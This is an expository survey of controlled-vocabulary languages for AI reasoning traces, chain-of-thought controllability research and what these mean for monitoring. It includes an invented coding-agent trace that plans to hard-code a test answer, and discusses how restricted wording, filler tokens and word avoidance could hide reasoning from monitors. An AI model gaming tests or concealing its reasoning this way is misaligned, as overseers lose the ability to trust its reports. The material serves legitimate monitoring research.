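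The drafts show one of these substitutions. REINFORCE gives every move in a game the same grade, so a blunder in a winning game counts as a good move. Specialists call such a grade noisy. Claude's draft used "noisy", which was forbidden because it has two syllables, and the published text has "a loud grade" instead. "Loud" is more common than most technical terms, but it doesn't suggest that the grade is unreliable. A clearer wording was available, since the text also uses "noise", which was allowed because it has one syllable.

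The metaphors are a problem mainly where the text doesn't explain them. It calls a model's internal picture of its environment a "doll house" and its estimate of future reward a "price tag", but these substitutions did no harm because the text explains both at some length before relying on them. By contrast, it says without explanation that "kin states tend to have kin values", meaning that similar situations should get similar estimates.

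Even a word that the text defines can change meaning later. "State" first means how things stand in a game. A later paragraph uses it that way when counting the possible "board states" in chess, but then describes an imaginary blackboard wider than "the state you live in". A person understands the change without noticing it, but a rule about syllables cannot distinguish the two uses.

Gwern concluded that models are "too good at finding obscure overloaded 1-syllable words" and that syllable count is a poor measure of difficulty. This is one writer's judgement of one text and its drafts, with no test on readers. Still, the examples are available to inspect, and they show that a model can follow a vocabulary rule and become less clear without trying to conceal anything.

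### The repair

Banning obscure short words one by one would take too long, so Gwern proposed a list of permitted words instead. The inspiration was "Up Goer Five", a 2012 comic by Randall Munroe that describes the Saturn V rocket using only the thousand most common English words. Gwern gave the criticism and a word list to GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and asked them to rewrite the rules. The resulting *Go-Speech Specification* describes the design they drafted but reports no experiment.

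The starting vocabulary is a copy of Wiktionary's list of 1,000 basic English words, which comes to 996 once duplicates are gone. Anyone who uses it must record which revision they copied, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Nobody can then add a word unnoticed. (The published specification leaves the spaces for these details blank.)

A writer may use the ordinary grammatical forms of a listed word, such as "walked" and "walking" for "walk", but not other words built from it, such as "actor" from "act". To use a word that isn't on the list, the writer must first define it in a sentence made of available words, as in Grow-Speech. The specification's example is "bot", defined as "a machine that acts on its own".

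The main addition is that a writer must also declare any listed word used in an unusual sense. "Fire" needs no explanation when it means flames, but a writer who wants to say that a neuron fires must first explain that sense. Similarly, a writer must explain "sharp" before using it to describe a score, but not a knife.

Under the specification's substitution test, a use of a word is legitimate if the sentence keeps its meaning when the word is replaced with its definition. "A bot can play a game" passes because it becomes "a machine that acts on its own can play a game". If "sharp" means "having an edge that cuts", "a sharp score" fails because it becomes "a score with an edge that cuts", and the writer must declare a new sense or choose another word.

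These rules would have prevented most of the problems in the children's text. The list excludes "apt", "loud", "kin" and "gut", and it includes "kitchen" and "over", so writers would no longer need to avoid those two words. But it also includes "sharp", "base" and "run", and only the rule about senses would stop a writer from giving them undeclared technical meanings.

The list suits language learners better than it suits reasoning. It has "jelly", "tram" and "uncle" but lacks "time", "because" and "unless". A model that is not allowed to write "because" can write "since", which is more ambiguous because it can also mean "from the time when". A developer would need a different list, or a long set of definitions before the model started work. The specification also exempts digits, file paths, code and any text the writer marks as raw from both the list and the sense rule, and these could make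 up much of a coding agent's trace.

The specification's worked example breaks its own rules by using three words that are not on the list. The first sentence contains "through", a definition contains "walls", and the writer declares a new sense of "state" as if the ordinary word were allowed. As with "calendar", a simple lookup would have found the errors, but models that could explain the rules in detail did not apply them reliably.

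### Checking the words and checking their meanings

Go-Speech separates two kinds of audit. The simpler one checks each word of a passage, from left to right, against the list, a table of permitted forms, and the definitions given so far. People can hear whether a word has one syllable but not whether it is one of the 996. This is a drawback for human readers but hardly matters for automated monitoring.

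Because the check is mechanical, software can also enforce it while a model writes. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation*, built an English conversation tutor for Chinese schoolchildren with word lists for four levels. Like Go-Speech, their system allows words outside the list if they have already come up, but it doesn't require a definition. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had a vocabulary violation rate of 41.7%, which rose to 45.4% after prompting. Constraining the words it could produce cut the rate to 9.4%, but lowered the average quality score from 4.15 to 4.00 out of 5. Reinforcement learning reached the same violation rate with a score of 4.30. When the researchers used the same kind of constraint to generate training dialogues, it caused grammatical errors and pointless repetition, which they needed another model to fix.

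The stricter audit also checks whether each word has a permitted meaning. Go-Speech is unfinished in this respect, because its specification lists 996 spellings but only a few sample definitions. For nearly every word, someone would have to write a definition before it could be substituted for the word.

Models could draft the dictionary's definitions, but simply telling them to use easy language isn't enough. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define words with several meanings. They counted an answer as complete if it covered every meaning or acknowledged that there were others. With an ordinary request, 69–84% of answers were complete, compared with 1–16% when the models were asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old. GPT-4o mini, for instance, explained "bat" in simple language as an animal and left out the sports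 equipment. A dictionary with such gaps would cause false alarms whenever a model used a missing sense honestly. Reminding the models that words can have several meanings helped a great deal, raising one model's share of complete answers for the five-year-old's version by 51 percentage points.

Even with good definitions, a checker must decide which one fits. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on this task using WordNet, a dictionary database that draws very fine distinctions between senses. The best model chose the right sense 95.6% of the time. At that rate, it would choose wrongly for about 13 of every 300 words with several possible senses in a trace, although many of those mistakes wouldn't matter.

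People also find the hard cases difficult. Philippov and colleagues gave three professional lexicographers 363 cases in which models had disputed the existing answer, and all three agreed on a sense in only 124. Some cases can't be settled from a single sentence. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" could mean the research or the document, and the lexicographers chose the document because the next sentence mentions a report.

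When the researchers merged WordNet's finest distinctions between senses, the experts agreed more often and the models were more accurate. Go-Speech could benefit from this, since its checker mostly has to determine whether a word has its ordinary meaning, not which of eight related meanings it has. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle, because a small model that the researchers released scored 90.5% and costs about 13 cents per million words checked.

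However, the models in this test chose from a supplied list of senses, and the sentences came from writers who meant to be understood. If a model gives a word a private meaning, no dictionary will list it, and the checker has to recognise that none of the definitions fits, even if one seems to.

### A coding agent's trace in three versions

An invented example shows how the two checks differ. A coding agent is working on the program for an online shop, and one test fails because of a bug. The agent decides to make the test pass without fixing the bug. It plans to hard-code the answer by writing the expected number into the program instead of having the program calculate it.

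| Version | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|
| Free English | The checkout test fails because the code adds the shipping cost twice. Fixing that bug properly would take a while. I'll hard-code the total the test expects, so it passes with the bug still there. |
| Word list alone | The test fails since we count one cost twice. The full fix is slow work. I will use the quick fix, so that the test can pass. |
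| Word list and declared senses | The test fails since we count one cost twice. The full fix is slow work. By "quick fix" I mean a change that lets the test pass but leaves the fault as it is. I will use the quick fix. |

Every word in the second and third versions is on the Go-Speech list. The second is the shortest, at 27 words compared with 35 for free English, and is the only one that doesn't reveal the plan. The list doesn't force the agent to be vague, since it also allows "I will make it return the answer the test expects and leave the fault there". A model's choice of wording may depend on whether its training has penalised open admissions.

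A keyword filter, which searches for suspicious words, would do best on the free version. It could flag "hard-code", though it would also flag programmers' many honest uses of the term. The word list removes "hard-code", "hack", "cheat" and "trick" but leaves "test", "fix" and "pass", which appear in any honest account of the same job. Declarations would make the filter useful again because they all begin with the same few words, so it could pick them out and send them to a more capable reader.

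A person checking many traces would probably read the second version as ordinary progress, because people often call a small but genuine repair a quick fix and nothing else in the sentence looks suspicious. The free version reveals the plan, but only to someone who knows what hard-coding is. Anyone could understand the plan from the third version, which is one sentence longer.

That burden would grow if the developer enforced Go-Speech strictly, because "test" and "pass" have special meanings in programming and would also need declarations. A reader going through a page of routine definitions may miss the one that matters. It would be better for the developer to supply a glossary of standard programming terms in advance, as aircraft manufacturers do for the names of parts. Any declaration in the trace would then be one the model added itself, so it would be worth reading.

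A model monitor could easily interpret the free version, and the declaration would add little beyond confirmation. With the second version, it would have to infer what "quick fix" means, perhaps from the contrast with "full fix". The rule about senses helps if the agent obeys it. But an agent could leave out the declaration and still write "I will use the quick fix". The lookup would accept that sentence, and so would the substitution test, because "I will use the quick repair" makes sense. The sentence is false, but a monitor can discover that only by looking at the code. If the rules allow "fix" to mean only a repair, the monitor can at least check whether the program still counts the cost twice.

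## What restricted reasoning costs in accuracy

Gwern's models worked out their explanations in ordinary English and then translated them. A model that has to reason in a restricted language has no ordinary English draft to work from, so the restriction can cause wrong answers as well as awkward sentences. No one appears to have measured the loss of accuracy for a full controlled language such as Go-Speech. In experiments with other restrictions, models lost anywhere from none to more than half of their correct answers, depending largely on how familiar they were with the required kind of writing.

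### Rhymes, short words and emoji

In 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, spent a week testing how well models reason under odd restrictions. They told Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025, to reason in rhyme, in short words, in a small vocabulary or in numbers only. The models worked on MorehopQA questions, which require chaining several facts, and arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The team tested the numbers-only rule only on MorehopQA, where it is less natural than in mathematics.

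The team deleted the text that broke the rule and then counted how many answers were correct, because marking every violation as a wrong answer would have penalised traces that mostly complied. They used a scale on which 0 is a model's accuracy with no reasoning and 100 is its accuracy with unrestricted reasoning. Every restriction except the numbers-only one scored above 0, so reasoning under it was better than not reasoning. When the models could write only numbers, they often gave an intermediate number as their final answer. Results differed considerably between the two models, and the team could not explain why.

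The deletions make these scores hard to interpret, because removing words from the middle of a trace can spoil reasoning that would otherwise have worked. Incomplete reasoning can even be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 17% of questions correctly when its reasoning was cut off at half its usual token budget, compared with 53% when it didn't reason. The restrictions themselves may therefore have reduced accuracy less than the ARENA scores suggest.

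The team also worried that the forbidden text had been doing the useful work. To find out, they put a token mask on Qwen2.5-7B so that it could reason only in emoji while solving school mathematics problems. Emoji reasoning still beat no reasoning, and adding the mask to the instruction barely changed the accuracy, so the model's occasional lapses into words had not been helping it. (The team had to discard some responses that they could not split into reasoning and answer, and the gain over no reasoning comes from the scores before that step.)

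Most of the emoji traces seemed meaningless. If Qwen had been translating its reasoning, it might have written five apple emoji for a problem about five apples, and traces like that should have led to more correct answers. The team found only a few such traces. They then rewarded Qwen for using emoji during reinforcement learning, hoping it would develop a picture language, but it learned to repeat the emoji from the example in its prompt.

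The team's best guess is that restricted reasoning is less accurate than free reasoning because converting reasoning into an odd format uses capacity that the model needs for the problem. They think it is still more accurate than no reasoning because almost any string of tokens gives the model more computation before it has to answer. Each extra pass through the layers lets the model do more work in parallel, but it cannot extend a chain of dependent steps the way a written intermediate result can.

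### Tokens that carry no information

The ARENA team took their arithmetic problems from a direct test of this idea at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, but sometimes put irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the problem and the answer. The text was the same for every problem, so it could not contain reasoning about a particular one. In another version, the prompt repeated the problem ten times.

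| Model | Immediate answer | Irrelevant text | Repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

These results support the ARENA team's explanation for Opus 4.5, which gained about 12 points from irrelevant text, but not for GPT-5.2, whose 1.2-point gain could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro lost more than 20 points. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found the same contrast in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, which tested 13 models. Irrelevant text raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11.2 points on nested arithmetic and 10.0 points on multiplication, while GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on one and lost 2.3 on the other. Restricted reasoning did help GPT-5.2 on the ARENA arithmetic problems, so the words left in its traces probably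 contained something useful, such as intermediate results.

The numbers-only result is also evidence against the idea that almost any extra tokens improve accuracy, since numbers did not help on MorehopQA. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a result in which irrelevant text raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on similar questions, which chain three facts. But on MorehopQA, models may have lost any gain from the extra tokens by mistaking an intermediate number for the answer.

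The ARENA results may also arise because models try harder, in some sense, when a prompt tells them to reason. Greenblatt tested a version of this with Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems. The model got 45.2% right when it answered immediately, 45.8% when the prompt said extra text would follow but none did, and 50.4% when the extra text appeared without explanation. At least for this model, the extra tokens themselves improved accuracy.

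It is less clear what the model does with the irrelevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of irrelevant text, and that text that helps one model may do nothing for another. In one test with Qwen3-235B, they prevented the irrelevant tokens from using information from the question, and the gain remained. The model cannot have been using those tokens to work on the problem, so some of the benefit must have another source, perhaps changes in how the model distributes its attention.

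The gains from irrelevant text are also small compared with those from real reasoning. Irrelevant text raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the same competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%, about an eighth of the gain from reasoning in writing, which raised it to 90.6%. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared shorter and longer traces written by the same model for the same question using the same plan. Across 25 models, the extra length made essentially no difference for those trained independently as reasoners, and where longer traces did help, the benefit came with added checking of the work. When Wang replaced every number in the traces with a placeholder, longer traces helped much more, but irrelevant text of the same length recovered none of that benefit.

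Accuracy under a restriction is therefore a rough sign of whether the trace contains information the model uses. If the model keeps most of the benefit of free reasoning, the trace probably does, although a reader may not be able to follow it. If the model keeps only a small part, the trace may contain no such information. A developer could check by replacing the trace with irrelevant text of the same length and counting how many correct answers stay correct.

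The second case is a problem for a monitor, because a trace could use only permitted words and improve the model's answers without showing how the model reached them. Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 an extra task alongside a multiplication, which it had to do without writing any working. Irrelevant text raised its success on the easiest version from 33.5% to 44.5% and did not reduce its accuracy on the multiplication. There was no significant gain on harder versions, and the researchers don't claim that a model could use this to evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

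Newer models may not need the extra tokens. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the nested arithmetic problems without visible reasoning, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.2, although the researchers had less control over how these two models answered than over how some others did. A restricted vocabulary wouldn't reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy on problems like these, because it can solve them without a trace.

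### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the best-known attempt to control the wording of a large model's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

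For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

The company added this figure directly to the rest of the reward. A 200-word English trace with ten Chinese words would score 0.95, and replacing those ten words with English would add 0.05. This is a weak incentive if a correct answer is worth 1, because a model would get more reward by keeping a Chinese word that made a correct answer even slightly more likely than by replacing it.

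The reward is a very loose word list restriction, because the list is the whole vocabulary of one language. Like any word list, it doesn't check what the words mean.

DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without the reward to measure its effect on accuracy. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer traces they can read. It reports the results only as a graph.

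Scores for DeepSeek's full-sized models suggest that a change of reasoning style can lower accuracy at first. An early version of R1, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, scored 59.0% on AIME, nearly 19 points below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The score rose to 74.0% after reinforcement learning that included the language reward, and the finished model reached 79.8%. These scores don't isolate the effect of the reward, since DeepSeek changed other parts of the training too.

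R1 may not have mixed languages less than R1-Zero. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave both models mathematics problems in Chinese. R1 switched languages on 27.1% of them and R1-Zero on 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, which may explain the discrepancy.

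### Models held to one human language

Li and colleagues also tested whether mixing languages helps QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese mathematics problems. A related model without reinforcement learning on correct answers switched languages in 8.8% of its answers. When a token mask prevented QwQ from writing English words in response to Chinese problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points.

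Some of the switches that the mask blocked were useful. In one, QwQ was writing in Chinese but used the English word "undefined" to describe a division when x is zero. One Chinese alternative can also mean "meaningless", and another can suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet. The English word is more exact and takes one token instead of two. Someone designing a short word list for reasoning would have to find and keep hundreds of such words.

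On fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, QwQ was more accurate when the mask restricted its reasoning to Chinese. It was already better at these questions in Chinese, but without the mask it still tended to switch to English. A restriction can therefore improve accuracy if it blocks a tendency that leads to errors, although a developer would have to know in advance which tendencies do so on which tasks.

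*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on difficult tasks, and that the languages mixed in the trace match those of the model's internal representations. If so, banning mixing would interfere most with reasoning on difficult tasks, where developers have most reason to read the traces.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found larger losses in accuracy in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, which tested six open models on questions in eleven languages. Asking the models to think in a given language often failed. One model almost always thought in English when asked to think in French. The researchers then began each trace with a sentence, written in the requested language, saying that the model would think in that language. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language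 from 46% to 98%.

The table gives the average accuracy of the two largest models before and after this change. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and MGSM of simple mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

Both models lost about a third of their correct answers on AIME but little or nothing on the simple problems. Smaller models lost a larger share on AIME, and the seven-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill lost more than half, with accuracy falling from 17.4% to 8.3%. A developer who tested a restricted language only on easy tasks could badly underestimate how much it reduces accuracy on harder ones.

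### Fewer words or unfamiliar writing

A restricted language might reduce accuracy because it has too few words for what the model needs to express, or because the model has seen little reasoning written that way. Training could make the model familiar with the style, but any loss caused by too few words would remain as long as the vocabulary stayed small.

Swahili and Telugu help separate the effect of a small vocabulary from that of unfamiliarity, because both languages have plenty of words but models have been trained on far less text in them than in English. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models given ready-made Swahili or Telugu reasoning usually answered more accurately when it had first been translated into English. The translation should not have added any steps, so models seem to use the same reasoning better when they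 read it in a familiar language. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, likewise found that accuracy can fall sharply when models reason in written codes that are rare in their training data, even when they can translate those codes accurately into English.

By contrast, models can often reason without much of ordinary English. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested instructions to reason about mathematics questions only in numbers or without proper grammar. Accuracy was about the same as with an instruction to be concise, and GPT-4o's traces were about half as long. This fits the ARENA result, since a list of numbers can record the steps of a calculation but not the name of a film director. *ORION* (2025) trained models to reason in a compact symbolic notation. These models kept 90–98% of the original model's accuracy while using between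 a sixteenth and a quarter as many tokens.

Those two experiments mainly shortened the traces, and a short trace can still draw on a large vocabulary. Ramji and colleagues provide a better test of vocabulary size. They taught a model 64 invented tokens, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by less than two percentage points. The model had never seen these tokens before, so training must also have made up for their unfamiliarity. After training, the model used a few of the tokens very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reuse them for recurring ideas.

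Unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter more than the number of words, although the "undefined" example shows that a missing word can matter too. On this evidence, a language like Go-Speech should reduce accuracy less than emoji or Swahili. Its words are common and its grammar is ordinary, so models have seen plenty of similar sentences. They have seen much less advanced mathematics or debugging written without technical terms, so they would probably still lose some accuracy on hard problems before any training in such a language.

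### What further training recovers

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on just 100 or 250 examples of mathematical reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. This made the model much more likely to reason in that language, but it still lost accuracy.

Longer training considerably reduces the accuracy loss. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine small models by reinforcement learning for 500 steps on puzzles and mathematics problems. One version of each model earned extra reward for reasoning in English, and another for reasoning in the language of the problem. In languages that the models had trained on, the English version scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. These averages cannot be compared directly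 with Qi's results because the models and many of the problems were different.

Some individual results were also worse than the averages. A one-billion-parameter model scored more than ten points higher on easy mathematics when it reasoned in English, especially on problems in Spanish, Thai and Swahili. Rewarding a larger model for reasoning in Bengali about Bengali problems lowered its scores on easy mathematics, while rewarding it for reasoning in English about the same problems raised them. A developer training a model on a controlled language would need to test it on many tasks outside the training set.

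A reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Dobler and colleagues therefore rewarded reasoning in a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces used it. Rewarding a language the model rarely uses can fail, as Jinnai (2026) shows in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*. Jinnai briefly fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on Japanese reasoning, then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps, only six of 192 traces contained any Japanese, and in those six the task had asked for Japanese. A version of the model with extensive further pretraining on Japanese text switched to Japanese in every trace within a few hundred steps.

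That version was no more accurate than models that reasoned in English, and it was less accurate on several tests in Japanese. Jinnai suspects this was because most of the training problems were in English. A controlled English would be a smaller change for most models than Japanese, but a model is unlikely to stay within a 996-word list for a whole trace by chance, so a developer would probably have to produce many worked examples in the restricted language before a reward for using it could have any effect.

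Training can also improve both accuracy and language control. *MET* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, another small model, on moral questions in several languages. Forcing the model to reason in the user's language lowered its accuracy by 2.17 points on average. After training on the task, it reasoned in the user's language and was more accurate than the original model. Some of that gain must have come from learning the task, so the restriction may still have lowered accuracy, but by less than the training raised it.

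Accuracy and compliance can both recover without the trace becoming much more readable. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when software recognised its trace as in the requested language, with a second reward based on a stronger model's judgement of the reasoning. The traces passed the language check but were often poor text, full of Chinese and English words. Checking every word, as Go-Speech does, would have caught the foreign words but not poor sentences made of permitted words.

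Jinnai's model developed a different odd habit, beginning 84.8% of its traces with a question about whether it was allowed to solve this type of problem, even when the problem was routine mathematics. The habit was unintended, and Jinnai attributes it to reinforcement learning. The question is grammatical Japanese in ordinary words, so neither a word list nor a language reward would remove it. A monitor reading it for the first time might reasonably think the model was checking its permissions.

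## Instructing a model to avoid words in its reasoning

A developer who wants to limit a model's reasoning to a word list could start by putting the list in the prompt. This fails with most reasoning models, because they follow instructions about their answers far better than instructions about their traces. Safety researchers have generally welcomed the failure, because a model that can't leave out a word when asked probably can't leave out signs of misbehaviour either. Low controllability is therefore a reason to trust the trace, and there may be less reason to trust it if a developer gets the model to obey a word list.

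### How often models obey

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six rules for writing the reasoning: use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the JSON data format, write only in capitals, or use no commas. The rule applied either to the trace or to a second account of the reasoning that the model had to include in its answer. The models followed the rule 57.3% of the time in their answers and 15.6% of the time in their traces. No model ever produced a trace in capitals or in JSON.

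The language rule was the main exception. DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time, perhaps because DeepSeek had rewarded the model for keeping its traces in one language.

Unlike these six rules, CoT-Control, the set of tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always failed in its traces, includes bans on words that matter to the question, such as "moles" in a chemistry problem. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports that when twelve models were told to avoid one specified word, the best, GLM-5.2, kept it out of 57% of its traces, and four models used it in every trace.

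Restricting a model to a list of allowed words is much more demanding than banning one word, because every word in the trace is a chance to break the rule. Suppose each word had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being off the list. About 37% of 1,000-word traces would contain only allowed words, but fewer than 1% of 5,000-word traces would.

Models also follow such instructions less often on hard problems. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its compliance across five sets of questions and found an average correlation of 0.78, meaning that models tended to comply less on the sets where they were less accurate. Five is a small sample, but the correlation stayed positive for every model after the researchers controlled for trace length. Asking a model to follow a word list would therefore be least reliable on the long traces from hard problems, which developers most want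 to read.

When the researchers told models that their traces had broken the rule and let them try again, average compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. Some of the gain was accidental, because models often wrote less on the second attempt and so met the word limit.

### Why they fail

Part of the problem is how traces begin. Qwen3-32B starts its reasoning with "Okay" 99.89% of the time, and an instruction about the trace lowers this only to 99.40%. If the rule is to write in capitals, "Okay" already breaks it, and the model may then continue in the same style. *The First Few Tokens Matter* tested this by blocking "Okay" and "Alright" only as the first token. Qwen's average score on eight rules rose from 8% to 25%, and to 49% when the prompt also included a worked example.

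This treatment helps much less with word bans, since "Okay" doesn't usually break them. The researchers also wrote the first 64 tokens of the trace for the model in the required style. This raised Qwen's score on the rest of the trace from 3% to 98% when it had to write in capitals, but only from 25% to 32% when it had to avoid a word. A model can apparently keep up a style once it has started, but avoiding a word requires it to notice each time the word is about to appear.

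Models may also attend too little to the request. The pseudonymous researcher abhayesian describes an experiment that an automated research system ran at Redwood Research, with fairly light human checking. The system trained a single vector and added it to the activations of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, at every token. Compliance with formatting rules not used to train the vector rose from 1.6% to 14.3%. Most of the effect came from increased attention to the words in the prompt that specified the format.

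abhayesian concludes that low scores may reflect a failure to draw out an ability that the model already has, since so simple a change is unlikely to teach a new skill. One commenter thought this went too far, because the changes that give models real new abilities in reinforcement learning may be about as simple. If abhayesian is right, low controllability was never as reassuring as it looked, because a model with its own reasons to control its trace might do so without any help from the prompt.

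### How little training it takes

In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian, working with METR, fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each. To make the examples, the researchers edited the models' ordinary traces to follow the *ReasonIF* rules, for instance by deleting the commas or having another model translate the text. They then tested the models on CoT-Control, where most of the instructions were not in the fine-tuning examples. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

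Word bans were among the instructions on which models improved most, although no training example had banned a word. The improvement may have carried over from two training rules that also required leaving something out, a ban on commas and a word limit. This matters for controlled languages because training on harmless rules about form made models better at suppressing particular words.

The test counted a trace as compliant if it replaced the banned word with a synonym. On a physics problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, gpt-oss-20b avoided the banned word "uncertainty" both before and after the fine-tuning by not naming the principle. Other rules were harder to combine with reasoning. When told to put "meow" between its words, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b obeyed but wrote nothing coherent.

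More training makes a model comply more often but lowers its accuracy. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 edited traces, which raised its compliance from 11% to 27% and lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%. Training on another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. They attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions differed from the test questions. Better examples might therefore avoid some of the loss.

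Nishimura-Gasparian thought leading developers were unlikely to train models directly to control their traces, and presented the result mainly as a warning about accidental training pressure. A developer who adopted a controlled language would do this training deliberately, with far more than 240 examples.

### A model that does obey

GPT-6 Astra follows instructions about its reasoning trace much more often than two earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports CoT-Control results for traces of similar length, because longer traces are harder to control. When traces ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all eight types of instruction, including the one to avoid certain words.

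Astra can write long traces in alternating capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, but the question asked for an official's name, which a model can recall without working anything out. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

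OpenAI does not know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the wording of the traces, and quite confident that architectural changes were not responsible. Controllability increased during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to solve problems without a trace. So a developer can't count on keeping controllability low just by leaving the trace ungraded.

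This is encouraging for a controlled language, because models may soon be able to follow a word list given in the prompt. But OpenAI also found a substantial drop in monitorability in the same model, and a reasoning trace is weaker evidence of what a model was thinking if the model obeys such requests.

### When the word goes but the topic stays

A model that avoids a word may still write about the same thing. A small pilot experiment from 2026 tested for this by running two models on each of 150 CoT-Control questions under three instructions: an ordinary request to reason, a request to avoid a word central to the question, and a request to use that word repeatedly.

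The author counted a trace as clean only if it contained neither the word nor a synonym. Nemotron 3 Super produced no clean traces when told to avoid the word, and gpt-oss-120b produced 14, or 9.3%. Failures usually came within the first 2% of the trace. Both models almost always used the word when told to use it.

To see whether the clean traces had also avoided the idea, the author used an embedding model. This is a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure compares each sentence of the trace with a sentence that names the forbidden concept:

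distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common, so a smaller distance means a closer meaning. Before measuring, the author replaced the forbidden word and its close synonyms with a placeholder so that the word itself would not affect the result.

| Sentences measured (gpt-oss-120b, told to avoid the word) | Clean traces | Traces with the word or a synonym |
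|---|---|---|
| Average over the trace | about 0.90 | about 0.85 |
| Closest sentence | about 0.78 | about 0.65 |

Sentences that did not mention the concept averaged 0.89 to 0.90. The closest sentences in the clean traces were nearer to the concept than this average, and the author concluded that the thought was still present without the word. If so, a monitor that reads for meaning would detect the concept where a keyword filter would miss it.

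The comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets the single closest sentence in a trace against an average over many sentences. The lowest of several dozen distances will normally be below the average even if nothing unusual is happening. A fairer comparison would use the closest sentence in traces on the same topic that are unrelated to the forbidden concept. There were also only 14 clean traces, all from one model.

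A reader of the pilot raised the more basic objection that the forbidden words were central to the questions, so any correct reasoning would be close to them just by staying on topic. A chemistry trace without the word "moles" still has to discuss amounts of substance. This explanation fits the pilot's other main result equally well. The question being answered accounted for about 90% of the variation in average distance, while which of the three instructions the model received accounted for less than half a percent.

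The author replied that a test with irrelevant forbidden words had shown no such dip, and that the distance did not fall steadily as the forbidden word became more frequent, so the measure was not just counting keywords. These checks show that the measure responds to the topic of a sentence, which the reader had not disputed, but they don't distinguish a suppressed thought from ordinary relevance. The author also argued that the distinction is unnecessary, because the question itself requires the concept and a monitor that reads for meaning would detect it in either case.

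That may be true of moles, but a monitor is usually looking for something the task does not require. A coding agent that must fix a failing test will write about the test whether or not it plans to cheat. If it leaves out the plan, the rest of the trace can stay on topic without revealing it. A more useful experiment would forbid models from mentioning a plan to cheat, then check whether traces from models that cheated were closer to the idea of cheating than traces from models that solved the same tasks honestly.

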